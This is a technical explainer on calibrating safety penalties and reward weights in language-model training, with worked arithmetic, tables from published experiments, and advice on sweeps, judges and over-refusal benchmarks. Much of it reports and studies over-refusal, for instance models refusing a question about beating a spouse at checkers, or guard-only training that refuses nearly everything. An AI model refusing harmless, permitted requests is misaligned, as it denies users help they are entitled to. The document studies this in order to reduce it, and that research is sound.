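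The search needs only samples from the reference model. The code draws several replies to each calibration prompt, scores them once with the reward and cost models, and reweights the stored scores for each λ it tries. In the earlier example, unsafe replies had no reward advantage on half the prompts and led by 4 points on the other half, and a constant penalty of 5 left 4.3% of replies unsafe. Suppose the cost is a flag and the limit is 1%. A search between 0 and 10 starts at λ = 5, moves up to 7.5, which leaves 0.4% unsafe, then down to 6.25, which leaves 1.3%, and settles at about 6.5. For a flag, λ is the constant C, so the method sets the size of a hard penalty without estimates of reward advantages.

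The limit still applies to the average across prompts. At λ = 6.5, about 0.04% of replies are unsafe on the prompts without a reward advantage and 2% on the others. Using a flag prevents safe replies with negative costs from offsetting unsafe ones, but low unsafe rates on easy prompts still allow higher rates on hard ones. A developer who cares about a particular kind of prompt could calibrate on that kind alone.

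A small β makes the calibration less reliable. At β = 0.1, raising a reply's combined score by one point multiplies its weight by about 22,000, so the estimate for each prompt depends on its single highest-scoring sample. Chittepu and colleagues prove an error bound for a finite calibration set and warn that the chosen λ may not suit prompts that differ from the calibration prompts.

In experiments, LARA improved the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. It did best when the model wrote several complete replies and the score was used to pick one. Those results approached those of models fine-tuned by direct methods. With methods that steer each token as the model writes, λ is only a rule of thumb, because the mathematics applies to whole replies.

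A one-sided penalty, which counts only cost above the limit, can also be used to select among finished replies. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* tested this on 80 prompts with ten candidate replies each. A human expert judged 76 of the selected replies from the CS-RLHF model safe, compared with 49 from the Safe RLHF model. Selection cannot produce a safe reply when all the candidates are unsafe.

### When both approaches give the same model

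In the exact solution, a fixed penalty and an adjusted multiplier can lead to the same model. Let λ* be the value at which the adjusted multiplier settles, and let $J$ now include the KL charge. Exceeding the limit by $v$ can then raise $J$ by at most $\lambda^* v$, because λ* is the price at which such a trade stops being worthwhile. The inequality from CS-RLHF's guarantee says that the best model under the fixed penalty must gain at least $\lambda v$. Both can hold only if

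$$\lambda v\le\lambda^* v,$$

and if λ is larger than λ*, this forces $v$ to be zero. Any fixed λ above λ* therefore meets the limit exactly and gives the same model as the adjusted multiplier. (This requires that some model can stay strictly below the limit, which is also Chittepu and colleagues' assumption.) The condition is much weaker than $\lambda\ge 2R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, although it may fail for a real network, which cannot represent every possible distribution of replies.

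The result applies to a penalty that stops once the cost falls to the limit, whereas Safe RLHF's seven fixed weights penalized cost even below the limit. With those weights, a ν above λ* pushes the average cost below the limit and keeps trading helpfulness for caution, as Dai and colleagues observed at 5 and above. A ν equal to λ* would match the adjusted multiplier, but they tried only two values between 0.5 and 5. Their evidence therefore supports the claim that an adjusted multiplier is easier to tune than an always-active weight on a graded cost, but it doesn't show that no fixed penalty can match the multiplier.

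CS-RLHF's on-off penalty behaves much like a multiplier that switches between zero and a fixed λ. When training hovers around the limit, the penalty has to be active just often enough to give an average weight of λ*. If λ* is 2 and the fixed λ is 20, the penalty would be on in about one batch in ten. In theory, raising λ to 30 would only make the penalty come on less often, so the loss of helpfulness reported at 30 must have another cause. Noisy averages from small batches could explain it, as could a limit that the average cost could never meet. If the limits really were −0.4 and −0.5, the penalty was on in every batch, and a higher λ would be expected to damage helpfulness.

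The adjusted multiplier responds to a moving average, so it lags behind the model and can overshoot. The update rule in Safe RLHF also raises it faster than it lowers it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* cites this instability as a reason for fixing λ, but its experiments do not measure the instability separately from the other differences between the methods.

A developer can set the constant for a hard penalty on flags by letting an adjusted multiplier settle and then freezing it. In the running example, where 20% of the reference model's replies are unsafe, unsafe replies lead by 2 points and β is 1, the multiplier would settle at about 5.2 under a limit of 1% flagged replies. Starting a fresh run with C = 5.2 removes the lag. Comparing the unsafe share across separate groups of prompts shows whether a low share on easy prompts is offsetting a high share on others. If the multiplier never stops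 rising, the limit is probably out of reach, for instance because the classifier flags nearly everything the model can say on some prompts.

Adjusting the multiplier during training works poorly for very low limits, because most batches then contain no flagged replies. A multiplier that reacts to single batches would drift down in those batches and jump whenever a flag appeared. At a limit of one flagged reply in 10,000, a moving average would have to cover at least several tens of thousands of replies, and by then the model may have changed. A more practical method is to calibrate the fixed penalty C at a limit of 1%, where flags are common enough to count, and then add β × ln 10 for each further tenfold reduction in the limit, which follows from the exact solution.

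## How penalties cause over-refusal, and the remedies

A larger penalty C makes unsafe replies rarer, but it also increases the penalty on safe replies that are wrongly flagged. Classifiers seldom flag refusals, so if the expected penalty from false flags is large enough, the model gets a higher expected reward by refusing, even when the question is harmless.

### The point at which refusing pays

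Suppose an answer to some prompt earns 3 points more helpfulness reward than a refusal. The classifier flags the answer with probability $q$ and never flags the refusal. On average, answering is then worth $3-qC$ points more than refusing, so refusing pays once

$$q>\frac{3}{C}.$$

Refusing has a higher expected reward than answering when $q$, the probability that the answer incurs the penalty $C$, exceeds $g/C$, where $g$ is the answer's lead over the refusal before the penalty. With a lead of 3 points, this threshold is 60% at C = 5, 15% at C = 20 and 3% at C = 100. A reward model that rates refusals fairly highly makes the problem worse because it shrinks the lead. With a lead of 1 point, the threshold at C = 20 falls to 5%.

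The KL term makes this switch gradual, because the exact solution multiplies the reference model's odds of answering by $e^{(3-qC)/\beta}$. The table gives the trained model's refusal rate at β = 1 if the reference model refuses 10% of the time.

| Chance that the classifier flags the answer | C = 5 | C = 20 | C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 45% |
| 15% | 1.2% | 10% | over 99% |
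| 30% | 2.4% | 69% | over 99% |

The threshold assumes that the model cannot predict which answers the classifier will flag, either because the classifier's errors are random or because the distinction is too subtle to learn. It therefore does not conflict with the earlier result that a hard penalty leaves the ranking of unflagged replies unchanged. A model that could predict the flags would write unflagged answers instead of refusing. If the classifier always flagged the same 15% of possible answers, the exact solution at β = 1 would raise the odds of answering about 17-fold, however large C was. Those odds would fall only if the classifier flagged more than 95% of possible answers.

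Real training probably falls between these cases. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* cites earlier work showing that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Those tokens commit the model to answering or refusing before it has written anything the classifier could flag, so their advantage reflects the average result of the answers that follow. That average improves as the model learns which sentences get flagged, but it has to keep answering to learn this. If C is very large, the model may start refusing most of the time before it has learned enough.

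### Larger penalties need more accurate flags

For any given C, the formula gives the highest false-flag rate at which answering still scores at least as well as refusing on average. With a lead of 3 points, that rate is 40% for the running example's penalty of 7.5 and 14% for the worst-case bound of 21.5.

Over-refusal depends on how often the classifier wrongly flags safe replies to each kind of question. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of all safe replies, but all the errors fall on one prompt in thirty, such as questions about medicines. The rate on those prompts is then 30%, and any C above 10 makes refusing them score higher on average than answering. With a cost model that wrongly flagged safe replies as often as Safe RLHF's did in the CS-RLHF paper's test, refusing would score higher at any C above 3.3.

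Some false flags come from differences in policy, since a classifier may apply its own policy correctly and still flag replies that a developer wants to allow. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares several classifiers and finds that WildGuard agrees well with the labels of one dataset but is far too strict for another. Running the classifier on the reference model's safe answers to sensitive but harmless prompts gives the false-flag rate $q$, and $g/q$ is then the largest penalty at which answering those prompts has at least as high an expected reward as refusing.

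A graded penalty reduces the effect of scoring errors near the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and an error raises a harmless answer's score from 0.45 to 0.55. Under a hard penalty of 20, the deduction jumps from 0 to 20, while a graded penalty of 20 times the score rises only from 9 to 11. But the graded penalty was already 9 before the error, three times the answer's lead over a refusal. The threshold formula also applies to a graded score if $q$ is replaced by the difference in score between the answer and the refusal. Grading therefore helps only if harmless answers to sensitive questions get scores close to a refusal's, or if the weight is moderate.

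### Flags that respond to words

Lambert recalls that several chat models released in 2023, most prominently the Llama 2 chat models, refused harmless questions because of single words such as "kill". The pattern has lasted. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of refusals across many models, cites recent work that traces many safety failures to overgeneralising from words or topics rather than to real harmful intent.

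A penalty can produce such refusals in two ways. First, the classifier can flag acceptable answers. A classifier that reacts to the phrase "lethal dose" will flag some correct answers to a nurse's question about paracetamol. If it flags 30% of them, answering still has a higher expected reward than refusing at C = 5, but not at C = 20. The model could keep answering in words that the classifier ignores, but a refusal is shorter and easier to find during training.

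Penalties can also cause over-refusal when the classifier is always right. If nearly all the training prompts that mention lethal doses are requests to harm someone, the model will learn to refuse when it sees the phrase. Training changes parameters that all prompts share, so learning to refuse one prompt also makes the model more likely to refuse prompts with similar wording. SafeDPO's refusals on XSTest appear to have this cause.

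The paper on adaptive safe context learning gives an example of over-refusal in a reasoning model. A user asked how to beat his wife at checkers. A model trained on written-out reasoning about safety rules connected the question with its rules on harassment and gender discrimination, and refused. The paper's own model considered the same rules, concluded that they did not apply, and gave advice on the game.

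Classifiers can also judge a reply safe because it is worded like a refusal, which *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) calls the refusal-cue shortcut. A classifier that does this would widen the reward gap in favour of refusing, and would miss an unsafe reply that opened with an apology.

### Penalties for refusing

The most direct remedy is to penalize unnecessary refusals. If refusing a harmless prompt carries a penalty of $F$, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing until the false-flag rate $q$ reaches $(3+F)/C$. At $C = 20$, setting $F = 5$ raises the tolerable false-flag rate from 15% to 40%.

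If the code cannot tell which prompts are harmless, it has to charge for refusals everywhere, and F then has an upper limit. On a harmful prompt, the full unsafe answer might also lead the refusal by 3 points. If the classifier misses a fraction $m$ of unsafe answers, refusing still pays only while $(1-m)C$ is larger than $3+F$. Together the two conditions give

$$qC-3\;<\;F\;<\;(1-m)C-3.$$

With $q$ = 30%, $m$ = 10% and a safety penalty of C = 20, any refusal penalty between 3 and 15 works. With C = 5, only refusal penalties below 1.5 work. A larger safety penalty therefore allows a wider range of refusal penalties, provided that the classifier separates safe from unsafe answers well.

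Qwen's training experiment compared a reward that doesn't penalise refusals with one that does. The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small model that can answer with or without written reasoning, using only the harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public set of harmful and harmless prompts. The guard-only reward was 1 if the classifier judged both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. A safe answer therefore earned no more than a refusal, so any risk of the answer being flagged as unsafe favoured refusing. The hybrid reward was the rule described earlier, which caps unsafe replies at −10 and refusals at −5 and otherwise gives the helpfulness score. Under that rule, an answer with a helpfulness score of 0 has a higher expected reward than a refusal until its chance of being flagged reaches 50%. For an answer with a score of 3, the limit is 62%.

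| Mode | Training | Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Refusals | Win rate on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | none | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| | guard-only | 99.7% | 100% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| | hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Reasoning | none | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| | guard-only | 99.7% | 100% | 95.2% | 11.7% |
| | hybrid | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% |

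The test set has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, and it is unclear from the report which of them the refusal column covers. If it covers all 2,210, the guard-only model without reasoning must have refused at least 135 or so of the harmless ones, or 64%. If it covers only the harmful ones, it does not measure over-refusal. In either case, refusals did not spread to ordinary work, since the guard-only model's win rate on Arena-Hard (a set of general requests) fell by only 1 to 2 points and its mathematics scores held steady.

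The measured loss of safety from the hybrid reward depends on the judge. The model trained with it was within 3 points of the guard-only model when rated by WildGuard, but when rated by Qwen3-235B, 13.5% of its replies were unsafe without reasoning, compared with 0.3% for the guard-only model. The hybrid reward also added both a helpfulness score and a cap on refusals, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

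SAFE-PRO, the method for image-reading models in *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, penalizes the refusal of harmless requests. Its reward gives 1.0 for a safe final answer and up to 0.2 for helpfulness, and subtracts 0.3 for refusing a harmless request. The penalty applies only to harmless control requests that the team mixed into the training data, so it never punishes a justified refusal. On MOSSBench, a test of harmless requests that look unsafe, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 19.7% of the time after training with the penalty, compared with 33.5% after training without it and 24.6% before training. The penalty did not make the model less safe in dialogues where the simulated user had a harmful aim, of which 15.8% ended in an unsafe reply with the penalty and 18.0% without it.

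The size of the charge matters too, and it may explain why the early runs with about equal weights on safety and over-refusal swung between the two failures. Suppose a model thinks that an ambiguous prompt is harmless with probability $b$. Leaving helpfulness aside, answering earns 1 if the prompt is harmless and 0 if it is not, so it is worth $b$. Refusing is worth $1-w\,b$, where $w$ is the weight on over-refusal. Answering pays once

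$$b>\frac{1}{1+w}.$$

At $w$ = 0.3, the model should answer when it is at least 77% sure that the prompt is harmless. At $w$ = 1, the threshold is 50%. If about half of the ambiguous training prompts are harmless, answering and refusing earn the same average reward at $w$ = 1, and noise in each batch determines which one training reinforces. That could produce the swings.

SAFE-PRO also lets the model ask the user a question instead of refusing when a request could be safe or dangerous. For example, given a photo of bleach and an acid cleaner with the instruction to follow the labels, the model asks whether the user plans to mix them. Removing this step raised over-refusal to 35.2%, slightly higher than the rate without the penalty for refusing. A penalty for refusing works best when the model has another safe reply available.

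Developers can also penalize over-refusal through the reward model's training data. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA prompted models to refuse safe prompts, then used these over-refusals as the rejected replies and normal answers as the chosen ones. A reward model trained on these pairs scores answers further above refusals on safe prompts. This raises $g$, and therefore the threshold $g/C$, without adding a separate term that needs its own weight.

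### Sensitive prompts in the training mix

Adaptive safe context learning (ASCL) combined a reward for answering with a large share of sensitive but harmless prompts. The model can look up safety rules in a separate document, and training teaches it when to do so. Training began with supervised learning on about 3,500 examples, followed by reinforcement learning with about five sensitive prompts for every two harmful ones. Under the rewards given earlier for sensitive prompts, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing until the chance of the answer being flagged reaches 67%, assuming the model gets the point for complying only when its answer is safe.

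The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. Safety is an average over five sets of harmful prompts. OR-Bench is a large collection of harmless prompts with risky wording. The last column averages four other tests of over-refusal, including XSTest. STAR-1 is an existing set of safety examples with written-out reasoning, and the "mix" version adds its harmless examples.

| Model | Safe replies | Refusals, OR-Bench | Refusals, four other tests |
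|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 65.7% | 19.8% | 2.6% |
| Untrained, one-sentence safety reminder | 77.8% | 41.9% | 5.2% |
| Supervised on STAR-1 | 90.2% | 63.3% | 11.7% |
| Supervised on STAR-1, mix | 83.1% | 57.2% | 8.4% |
| ASCL, supervised stage | 96.0% | 47.2% | 8.6% |
| ASCL, after reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Reinforcement learning made the model both safer and less prone to refuse, which few methods do. However, most of the reduction in refusals was on OR-Bench, which also supplied the sensitive training prompts. On the other four tests, the model still refused more than twice as often as the untrained one. The paper's average, 6.0% both before and after training, does not show this difference. Classifiers from the same family provided both the training reward and the final judgements, which may favour the trained model.

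The team credits part of the result to a variant of GRPO that gives extra weight to the rarer choice in a group, whether that is looking up a rule or answering directly. Ordinary GRPO with the same reward was equally safe and refused slightly less often, 4.4% on average against 6.0% for the variant. The reward and the prompts therefore explain the drop in refusals, and the reweighting mainly helped on general reasoning tests.

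In a related experiment, the model was consulting the rules too often, so the team subtracted a small penalty of 0.1 from the reward each time it did so on a sensitive prompt. Within 50 steps, the model had stopped consulting the rules on such prompts altogether. GRPO's division, which magnifies small differences between otherwise equal replies, probably contributed. A penalty on refusals could overshoot in the same way, so it should not apply where refusing is right.

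### Milder penalties for borderline replies

Another remedy keeps the full penalty for clear violations and applies a smaller one to doubtful cases. Suppose that, before penalties, answering some kind of question scores 3 points higher than refusing, and that a classifier wrongly labels 25% of the answers borderline and 1% clearly unsafe. With a penalty of 20 for both labels, the expected penalty is 5.2, so refusing scores higher. If the penalty for borderline answers is 4 instead, the expected penalty is 1.2, and answering still scores 1.8 points higher than refusing.

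The milder penalty must still be larger than an unsafe reply's lead over the refusal. If a borderline reply is in fact unsafe and scores 3 points above the refusal, a penalty of 4 puts it 1 point below, while a penalty of 2 leaves it 1 point above. The scheme therefore works only if most of the harmless answers that the classifier wrongly flags fall in the borderline band and most severe violations fall outside it.

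The Qwen classifiers label a text "controversial" if its safety depends on context or policy, and the developer decides whether to treat that label as safe or unsafe. In tests of a 4-billion-parameter classifier, choosing the better treatment for each test set raised the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) for judging prompts by about 10 points on two sets with permissive policies. The gains were smaller for judging replies, which is what a reward needs. The score rose by about 2 points on two of the seven sets and 5 on a third, and changed by less than 1 point on the other four. These results somewhat overstate the label's benefit because the team chose the better treatment after seeing the scores.

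These figures concern classification. The guard-only training run gave controversial replies zero reward, the same as clearly unsafe ones, so it did not test a milder penalty for them. The closest evidence from training comes from OpenAI's safe-completions, which grades violations by severity but differs from a two-level penalty in several other ways. The case for the two-level penalty rests mainly on the arithmetic.

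### Separate rewards for reasoning and answer

Qwen's rewards penalise unsafe reasoning as heavily as an unsafe answer. This may make responses to harmless prompts more likely to be flagged, because deciding whether a request is dangerous can require spelling out the dangerous interpretation. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, instead propose SEAR, which rewards the model on harmful prompts for exploring the harmful interpretation in its reasoning and for giving a safe final answer.

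They first examined four open reasoning models on 1,000 harmful prompts. The reasoning rarely explored anything harmful, but when it did, the answers tended to be harmful too. They concluded that reasoning in such models often just confirms an earlier decision to refuse or comply.

On harmful prompts, SEAR rewards the reasoning for being harmful, using a moderation service's score capped at 0.3, and rewards the answer with 1 minus its own harmfulness score. On harmless prompts, the reward for the whole reply is the average of a helpfulness score and a judge's rating of how far it refuses. Two simpler designs failed. The first gave every token the sum of the reasoning and answer rewards, and the reasoning grew more and more harmful, even on harmless prompts, where the answers also became less helpful. The second also skipped replies whose answers were already as safe as possible, and the reasoning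 became less harmful, the reverse of what the reward was meant to encourage. The final version computes separate advantages for the reasoning tokens and the answer tokens.

Kim and Kumar compared three rewards on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same data. For each reward, they trained four models and averaged their weights. The score combines the share of attacks the model resists with the share of ambiguous but harmless prompts it answers.

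| Reward on harmful prompts | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Safety of the answer only | 0.892 |
| Sum of both rewards on every token | 0.910 |
| Separate rewards for reasoning and answer | 0.930 |

All three runs used the refusal judge on harmless prompts, so the gain is in addition to any effect of penalizing refusals. The gain is small, and because the four runs were merged, the results don't show how much scores vary between runs. The combined score is a quadratic mean, which slightly favours uneven results. A model with 100% safety and 80% compliance would score 0.906, while one with 90% on both would score 0.900.

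The SEAR model also gave safer answers than the model trained on answer safety alone when an attacker wrote the first sentences of the reasoning. Its answers scored 0.90 for safety against 0.87 on one set of harmful prompts, and 0.82 against 0.77 on another. Because the model writes harmful text in its reasoning by design, the method is a poor fit for products that show the reasoning to users.

### Data mix or penalty

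One objection is that over-refusal comes from the mix of training data rather than the penalty. The supervised results in the ASCL table support this. Training on STAR-1 without any penalty raised refusals on OR-Bench from 19.8% to 63.3%, and a single sentence in the prompt, with no training, raised them to 41.9%. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 54.5% of OR-Bench prompts after training on STAR-1, but only 9.3% after training on SafeChain, another supervised safety dataset. The human-label baseline for Rule Based Rewards had a similar problem until the team fixed its data.

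Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, also found that results depend heavily on the dataset. They trained one reasoning model on three supervised safety datasets, and only STAR-1 consistently made the model safer. But one of their two safety benchmarks counts refusals as the safe outcome, and they ran no test on harmless prompts, so part of STAR-1's advantage may be over-refusal.

Other experiments kept the data fixed and changed the reward. Qwen's two runs used the same harmful prompts, and refusals fell from 96.6% in the first to 5.3% in the second. Removing SAFE-PRO's penalty for refusing raised refusals by 14 points, and multiplying the hand-set weights in Rule Based Rewards by ten cut 2.6 points from the share of safe requests answered. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) also holds the data and settings constant, but it tests a change to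 supervised training that is meant to keep updates from strengthening refusal. It measures how much this change reduces the model's preference for refusing.

The two explanations are compatible because the data mix and the penalty enter the same formula. Suppose the model cannot yet tell harmful prompts from harmless ones that resemble them, and a share $b$ of these similar-looking prompts is harmless. Answering earns 3 points more than refusing on all of them, and costs C on the harmful ones. With a charge F for refusing the harmless ones, answering pays if

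$$b>\frac{C-3}{C+F}.$$

| Penalty C | Charge for refusing F | Harmless share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 40% |
| 20 | 0 | 85% |
| 20 | 5 | 68% |
| 20 | 20 | 43% |
| 100 | 0 | 97% |

A mix that is adequate at C = 5 can therefore cause widespread refusal at C = 20. General chat prompts do not count towards $b$, because the model can easily tell them from harmful ones. Half the prompts in SEAR's training data were harmless, but only a tenth of those were sensitive prompts from OR-Bench, so there was one lookalike for every ten harmful prompts.

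The requirement eases as the model learns to tell harmful prompts from harmless lookalikes, which takes examples of both. In the STAR-1 comparison, adding harmless examples alone lowered refusals by about 4 points on average, but it also lowered safety by 7. A developer who raises C should therefore add harmless lookalikes and a penalty for refusing them in the same run.

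## Testing a penalty setting and judging the result

The best penalty depends on the reward model, the classifier and the training prompts, so a value from a published run is only a starting point. Finding the best penalty takes a sweep, which is a set of training runs that differ only in the penalty and are all evaluated with the same tests.

### Setting up the sweep

The sweep starts by measuring the reward scale. The developer samples eight replies from the reference model to each of several hundred prompts, scores them with the helpfulness reward model, and computes the variance among the replies to each prompt. The spread, S, is the square root of the average variance. The developer also uses these replies to set limits on C. The lower limit depends on how much higher unsafe replies score than safe ones on helpfulness, and the upper limit depends on how often the classifier flags safe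 replies.

The developer next trains with C set to 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times S. Doubling the penalty covers a wide range with few runs. The run at zero shows the effect of helpfulness training by itself, and the run with the largest penalty should produce a model that is visibly too cautious. If it doesn't, the range is too short. After this coarse pass, the developer tries values on either side of the best one.

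Everything except C stays fixed between runs, including the number of training steps, the group size, the prompts and β, which the BSO paper leaves out. If the code clips rewards, two large values of C may have the same effect.

The weight on the soft safety score needs its own sweep. If flagged replies average 0.2 on the score and unflagged ones 0.9, a weight of about 14 gives the same average gap as a hard penalty of C = 10, so 7, 14 and 28 are sensible weights to try. A comparison of hard and soft runs is fair only if they have the same unsafe rate. Otherwise, it mostly reflects which scheme had the stricter setting.

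Results vary with the random seed, which a single published figure doesn't show. By Kim and colleagues' figures for three seeds, SafeDPO's lead over Safe RLHF in helpfulness is only about twice its standard error (the typical error of an average). With three runs of each method, the lead would have to be about four times its standard error to pass the usual 5% test, so it could be chance. SafeDPO's lead in average cost is 5.5 standard errors, so it is probably not chance. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* averages the results of its trained models over five seeds. One way to limit compute is to run one seed per value in the coarse pass and three to five for the two or three best candidates.

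### What to measure at each setting

A judge that played no part in training should check replies for safety, because the training classifier cannot identify the unsafe replies it missed. Outside judges also make mistakes. When GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than its predecessor on a jailbreak test, OpenAI traced some of the errors to the grader. People should read the replies that the judge flags and a random sample of those it passes. Suppose the judge flags 12 of 2,000 replies and people confirm that 5 are unsafe, a rate of 0.25%. If they also read 300 of the replies the judge passed and find nothing unsafe, up to 1% of the passed replies could still be unsafe, so the true rate could be as high as 1.2%.

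Refusals of harmless prompts are easier to interpret on a scale than as a yes or no. Kim and Kumar's judge rates severity from 1 (a direct answer) to 5 (a refusal that also blocks safe related requests or lectures the user). Level 2 covers hedged or partial answers and refusals that offer a useful alternative. A rise from level 1 to level 2 on harmless prompts is a loss of helpfulness that a search for words like "sorry" could miss. The judge's instructions in *Revisiting Over-refusal* state that every request is benign, so the judge only has to decide whether the model refused.

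The last measurement detects reward distortion by checking agreement with the original ranking of safe replies. The developer can take several safe replies to each prompt, written by the reference model, and compute $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for each. Agreement is the share of pairs that this quantity puts in the same order as the helpfulness reward. The exact solution would give 100% and chance would give 50%, while the run at C = 0 shows how much agreement is realistic. The developer should leave out pairs with nearly equal rewards, because their order is mostly noise.

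Measuring agreement separately on pairs that include a refusal helps explain a drop. If agreement falls only on those pairs, the model has learned to favour refusing. If it falls on all pairs, the penalty is probably swamping the helpfulness signal, as happens when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and shrinks the differences among unpenalized replies.

### How many prompts a claim needs

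A test without failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. For a rate of 1.5% and 200 prompts, that chance is about 5%, which gives the 1.5% upper limit for SafeDPO on XSTest. In general, if $n$ prompts produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 prompts without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

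The more failures a test finds, the more prompts it needs to support the same claim. With one failure in $n$ prompts, the upper limit on the failure rate is about $4.7/n$, and with five it is about $10.5/n$. A test with five failures therefore needs about 1,050 prompts to support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

These figures assume independent prompts, and ten rewordings of one request provide little more information than one. Several replies to the same prompt also provide less information than the same number of independent replies. If the outcomes of four replies to a prompt have a correlation of 0.5, then 800 replies to 200 prompts provide about as much information as 320 independent ones.

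Comparing two settings takes more data than testing one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 4% and 8%, a developer needs about 550 harmless prompts for each setting, more than twice the number in XSTest. Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number needed, because only the prompts on which their results differ matter. In Kim and colleagues' test on 798 prompts, the cost model judged SafeDPO's reply safe and Safe RLHF's unsafe on 72 prompts, and the reverse on 9. Two equally safe models would split those 81 prompts about evenly. A difference can't be significant at the 5% level with fewer than six such disagreements, and if there are only six, all must favor the same model.

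Choosing the best of many runs also tends to overstate how good that run is. Suppose seven settings all have a true refusal rate of 3%. On 250 prompts, the lowest of the seven measured rates would typically be about 1.5%, even though that setting is no better than the others. The chosen setting therefore needs a second test on new prompts.

### Judges that count safety as helpfulness

Language models used as judges often give safe replies higher marks for helpfulness, even when told to judge only helpfulness. In the SafeDPO appendices, one test question asks for the best scams to take people's money. The model trained only on helpfulness listed several, and GPT-4 gave its reply 1 or 2 out of 10 for helpfulness. SafeDPO's reply suggested legal ways to earn money and scored between 8 and 10, although it did not answer the question.

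This bias can hide the loss of helpfulness caused by a large penalty. When a higher C turns an unsafe answer into a polite refusal, the judge raises both the safety score and the helpfulness score, so the stricter setting seems not to reduce helpfulness.

To separate helpfulness from safety, Kim and colleagues compare helpfulness only on prompts where both replies are safe. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, SafeDPO beat the helpfulness-only model in 84.5% of all comparisons but in 62.1% of those where both replies were safe. The restriction therefore removes about two thirds of SafeDPO's lead over an even split. Against Safe RLHF, its win rate fell from 65.9% to 59.7%.

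The filtered comparison also has weaknesses. The published percentages imply that the comparison with the helpfulness-only model kept only about 285 of some 800 prompts, all of which even that model answered safely. A judge may also favour the more cautious of two safe replies. Adding ordinary requests, where nearly every reply is safe, makes the measure of helpfulness depend less on the filter.

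The judge's instructions also affect the scores. In one example from the appendices, a user asks whether to punch a colleague in the face or the stomach, and Safe RLHF's reply tells the user not to do it and to talk to the colleague instead. GPT-4 gave this reply 10 for helpfulness under one set of instructions and 1 under another, and 10 for harmlessness both times. The instructions should therefore stay the same throughout a sweep, and people told to ignore safety should rate a sample of the replies.

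### Benchmarks for over-refusal

General ability tests are a poor substitute for tests of over-refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) measured two jailbreak defences that kept refusals below 1% on science, mathematics and coding questions. On XSTest, which tests over-refusal, the same defences raised refusals by 8 and 16 percentage points.

XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts, few enough for a person to read every reply in an afternoon. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts in ten categories, according to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026). Researchers often use subsets. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 962 filtered prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest, and counted indirect refusals as well as direct ones. Two papers can therefore report OR-Bench refusals that are not comparable, because they used different prompts or counted refusals differently.

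The older over-refusal tests may be too easy for recent large models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran six models on ten public test sets and describes the classic over-refusal sets as close to saturated, which leaves little room to tell models apart. It counts a refusal only when two judges from different model families agree, and it records blocks by the provider's classifier separately. XSTest and OR-Bench are still informative for a small open model, as the refusal rates in the adaptive safe context learning experiments show.

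*AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models that take audio input. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of the benchmark's harmless requests that sound harmful. The same model's refusal rate also changed noticeably with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The study of legal prompts found more refusals when the prompt invoked legal authority. A developer should therefore run these tests with the system prompt that the product will use.

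*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced a public index on 1 December 2026 that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, and gives refusals more weight. The index includes a version of OR-Bench. The first edition covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, so it would not detect excessive caution in areas where the right response is a matter of judgement. It also tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but open models without safety classifiers, so comparisons between the two groups are unreliable evidence about training.

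### What system cards report

Developers of the largest models publish system cards, which describe safety tests done before release. Their summaries present the balance between violations and refusals mostly in words:

| Model | Date | Violations | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | slightly fewer harmless replies than Opus 5 in single-turn tests | rare |
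| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging prompts | fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | jailbreak resistance had worsened, so OpenAI adjusted refusals of high-risk requests | no figure in the safety overview's highlights |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the second from OpenAI's safety overview, and the third from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic's agent tests show the trade-off most clearly. Without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

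Even exact rates would be hard to compare between cards. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed jailbreak prompts on which all its models were consistently safe. If 10 of 1,000 prompts produce a violation and the developer removes 900 that never do, the reported rate rises from 1% to 10% though the model hasn't changed. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warns that figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from those it published earlier. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi complains that Google compared its model with whichever predecessor made it look better.

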